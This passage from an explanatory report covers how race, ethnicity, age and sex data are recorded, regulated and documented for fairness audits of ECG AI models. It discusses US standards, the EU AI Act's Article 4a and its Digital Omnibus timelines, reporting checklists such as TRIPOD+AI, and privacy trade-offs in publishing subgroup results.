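EchoNext's combined column allows only one value and has no Middle Eastern category, so it doesn't match the federal standard as revised in 2024. The standard applies to federal agencies and does not by itself require hospitals to change their forms. Agencies were given until March 2029 to comply, and the government could revise the standard again. American datasets may therefore mix two systems for years. A Lebanese American patient could be recorded as White in 2023 and as Middle Eastern later, which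 would make a model's results for "White" patients hard to compare over time. Dataset publishers should state which version of the standard staff used.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that data archives base a standard reporting template on this directive or on the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Since 2021, the NIH has required researchers it funds to report each participant's age, sex or gender, race and ethnicity in annual progress reports. However, these reports go to the NIH, so the public dataset may still lack this information.

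### The EU AI Act

European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health, but not age or sex. A European developer therefore needs a specific legal ground to collect patients' ethnic origin for an audit.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which keeps this permission and extends it to hospitals that use such systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. The European Union's stated reason is that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system.

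The developer must meet six conditions. For an ECG company that wants to compare errors by ethnic origin, they would work roughly like this:

| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough | It must explain why, for example, an anonymised American dataset can't answer the question |
| Limits on re-use, strong security and pseudonymisation | It can't freely use the ethnicity column for another product |
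| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff may see the column |
| No transfer to other parties or access by them | It can't give outside researchers the column to repeat the audit |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | It may need new data to audit the next version |
| Written reasons in the company's records | It must record why the processing was strictly necessary |

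Article 4a covers finding and correcting bias, so a clinic that wanted to enter every patient's ethnic origin into a model would probably need another legal ground. Thresholds by ethnic group are also hard to reconcile with Article 4a, because they require data on ethnic origin for as long as the clinic uses the model, and the article requires deleting that data after the bias is corrected.

In January 2026, when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reports. The final text uses the words "strictly necessary" for all organisations it covers.

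The permission already applies, but the duty to look for bias takes effect later for medical devices. Software that diagnoses heart disease is usually high-risk because European device law requires an independent body to assess it. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for such products by a year, to 2 August 2028. A model on sale by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

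The requirements may never apply in their present form to ECG software. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate proposal to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. This would exempt them from the high-risk requirements, though the European Commission could reintroduce some later. So far, the Omnibus has made this move only for machinery.

The proposal might also remove the new permission. The amended Act lists the few articles that apply to high-risk products in Section B, and Article 4a is not among them. Read literally, the Act would no longer require ECG developers to look for bias or give them a legal ground for using ethnic origin to do so. They would need another legal ground in data protection law, such as the provisions for scientific research.

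The European Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such checks, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2026), the full Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

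### What datasets and papers should document

Reporting standards can apply to research that no regulator examines, and two of them cover most of what an ECG fairness audit needs. One is the STANDING Together recommendations for health datasets, which an international group published in December 2024. Under these recommendations, publishers should describe which groups a dataset includes, how staff recorded and categorised personal attributes, and why information is missing. Users of the data should report a model's performance in the groups that matter for its purpose.

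TRIPOD+AI, published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Researchers using it should describe known health inequalities between groups, explain what they did about fairness, and report performance in important subgroups. A paper on an ECG model should therefore state whether age and sex were inputs.

Papers that apply machine learning to health records often omit demographic details. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2020 review of 164 such papers, in which race and ethnicity were missing from 64%, socioeconomic status from 92%, sex or gender from 24% and age from 21%. The papers also rarely made clear whether demographic fields were model inputs.

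*Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* (2024) introduced BEAMRAD, a tool for checking how well publishers describe public datasets, and applied it to ECG recordings, MRI scans and photographs of the retina. Documentation differed widely between datasets, even though guidelines exist. Publishers commonly described the equipment and how staff acquired the data, but were inconsistent in reporting how experts assigned the diagnoses, how often those diagnoses were wrong, and the data's limitations.

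These findings cover all three kinds of data together, so ECG datasets may be somewhat better or worse. Users need the missing details to judge label bias. PTB-XL is a good example to follow because Wagner and colleagues report what share of the diagnoses came from cardiologists and what share from software.

Following a reporting checklist doesn't guarantee that a paper's numbers agree. The amyloidosis audit followed TRIPOD+AI, but its main text lists 3,368 patients with 176 cases, while its summary figure lists 3,416 patients with 177. This discrepancy is separate from the 22 unexplained cases.

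### Privacy and the data an audit needs

A fairness audit works best with detailed attributes for every patient, but those details make patients easier to identify. Some protections barely limit the audit. For example, grouping everyone aged 90 or over hides their exact ages but still allows a comparison of old and young patients. Leaving out race, as the open ECG datasets do, makes it impossible to compare racial groups.

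Withholding small counts makes it harder for readers to judge how uncertain a result is. In the amyloidosis audit, they see a sensitivity of 80% for Hispanic patients but not that it is based on five cases. Withholding the count didn't fully protect it either, because readers can work it out from the published percentages. A confidence interval would show the uncertainty, but it can also reveal a small count.

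Another option is to add random noise to published counts. Shifting each count by up to two patients would hardly affect the result for white patients, since EchoGo detected about 85 of the 103 who had the disease. But it detected four of the five Hispanic patients who had the disease, and the same noise could change that four to anything from two to six. Noise therefore distorts results most for the groups with the least data.

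Hospitals can avoid part of the conflict by testing a developer's finished model themselves. Hospital staff run the model on local ECGs, join the predictions to the race field, and return only the error rates for each group, so the developer never sees an individual's race. This would suit American hospitals that record race but don't release it, and it comes closer to complying with the European ban on passing such data to others. Outside researchers could check the result only if the hospital agreed to run the test again. If a group has few patients, even a table of error rates might reveal something about one of them.
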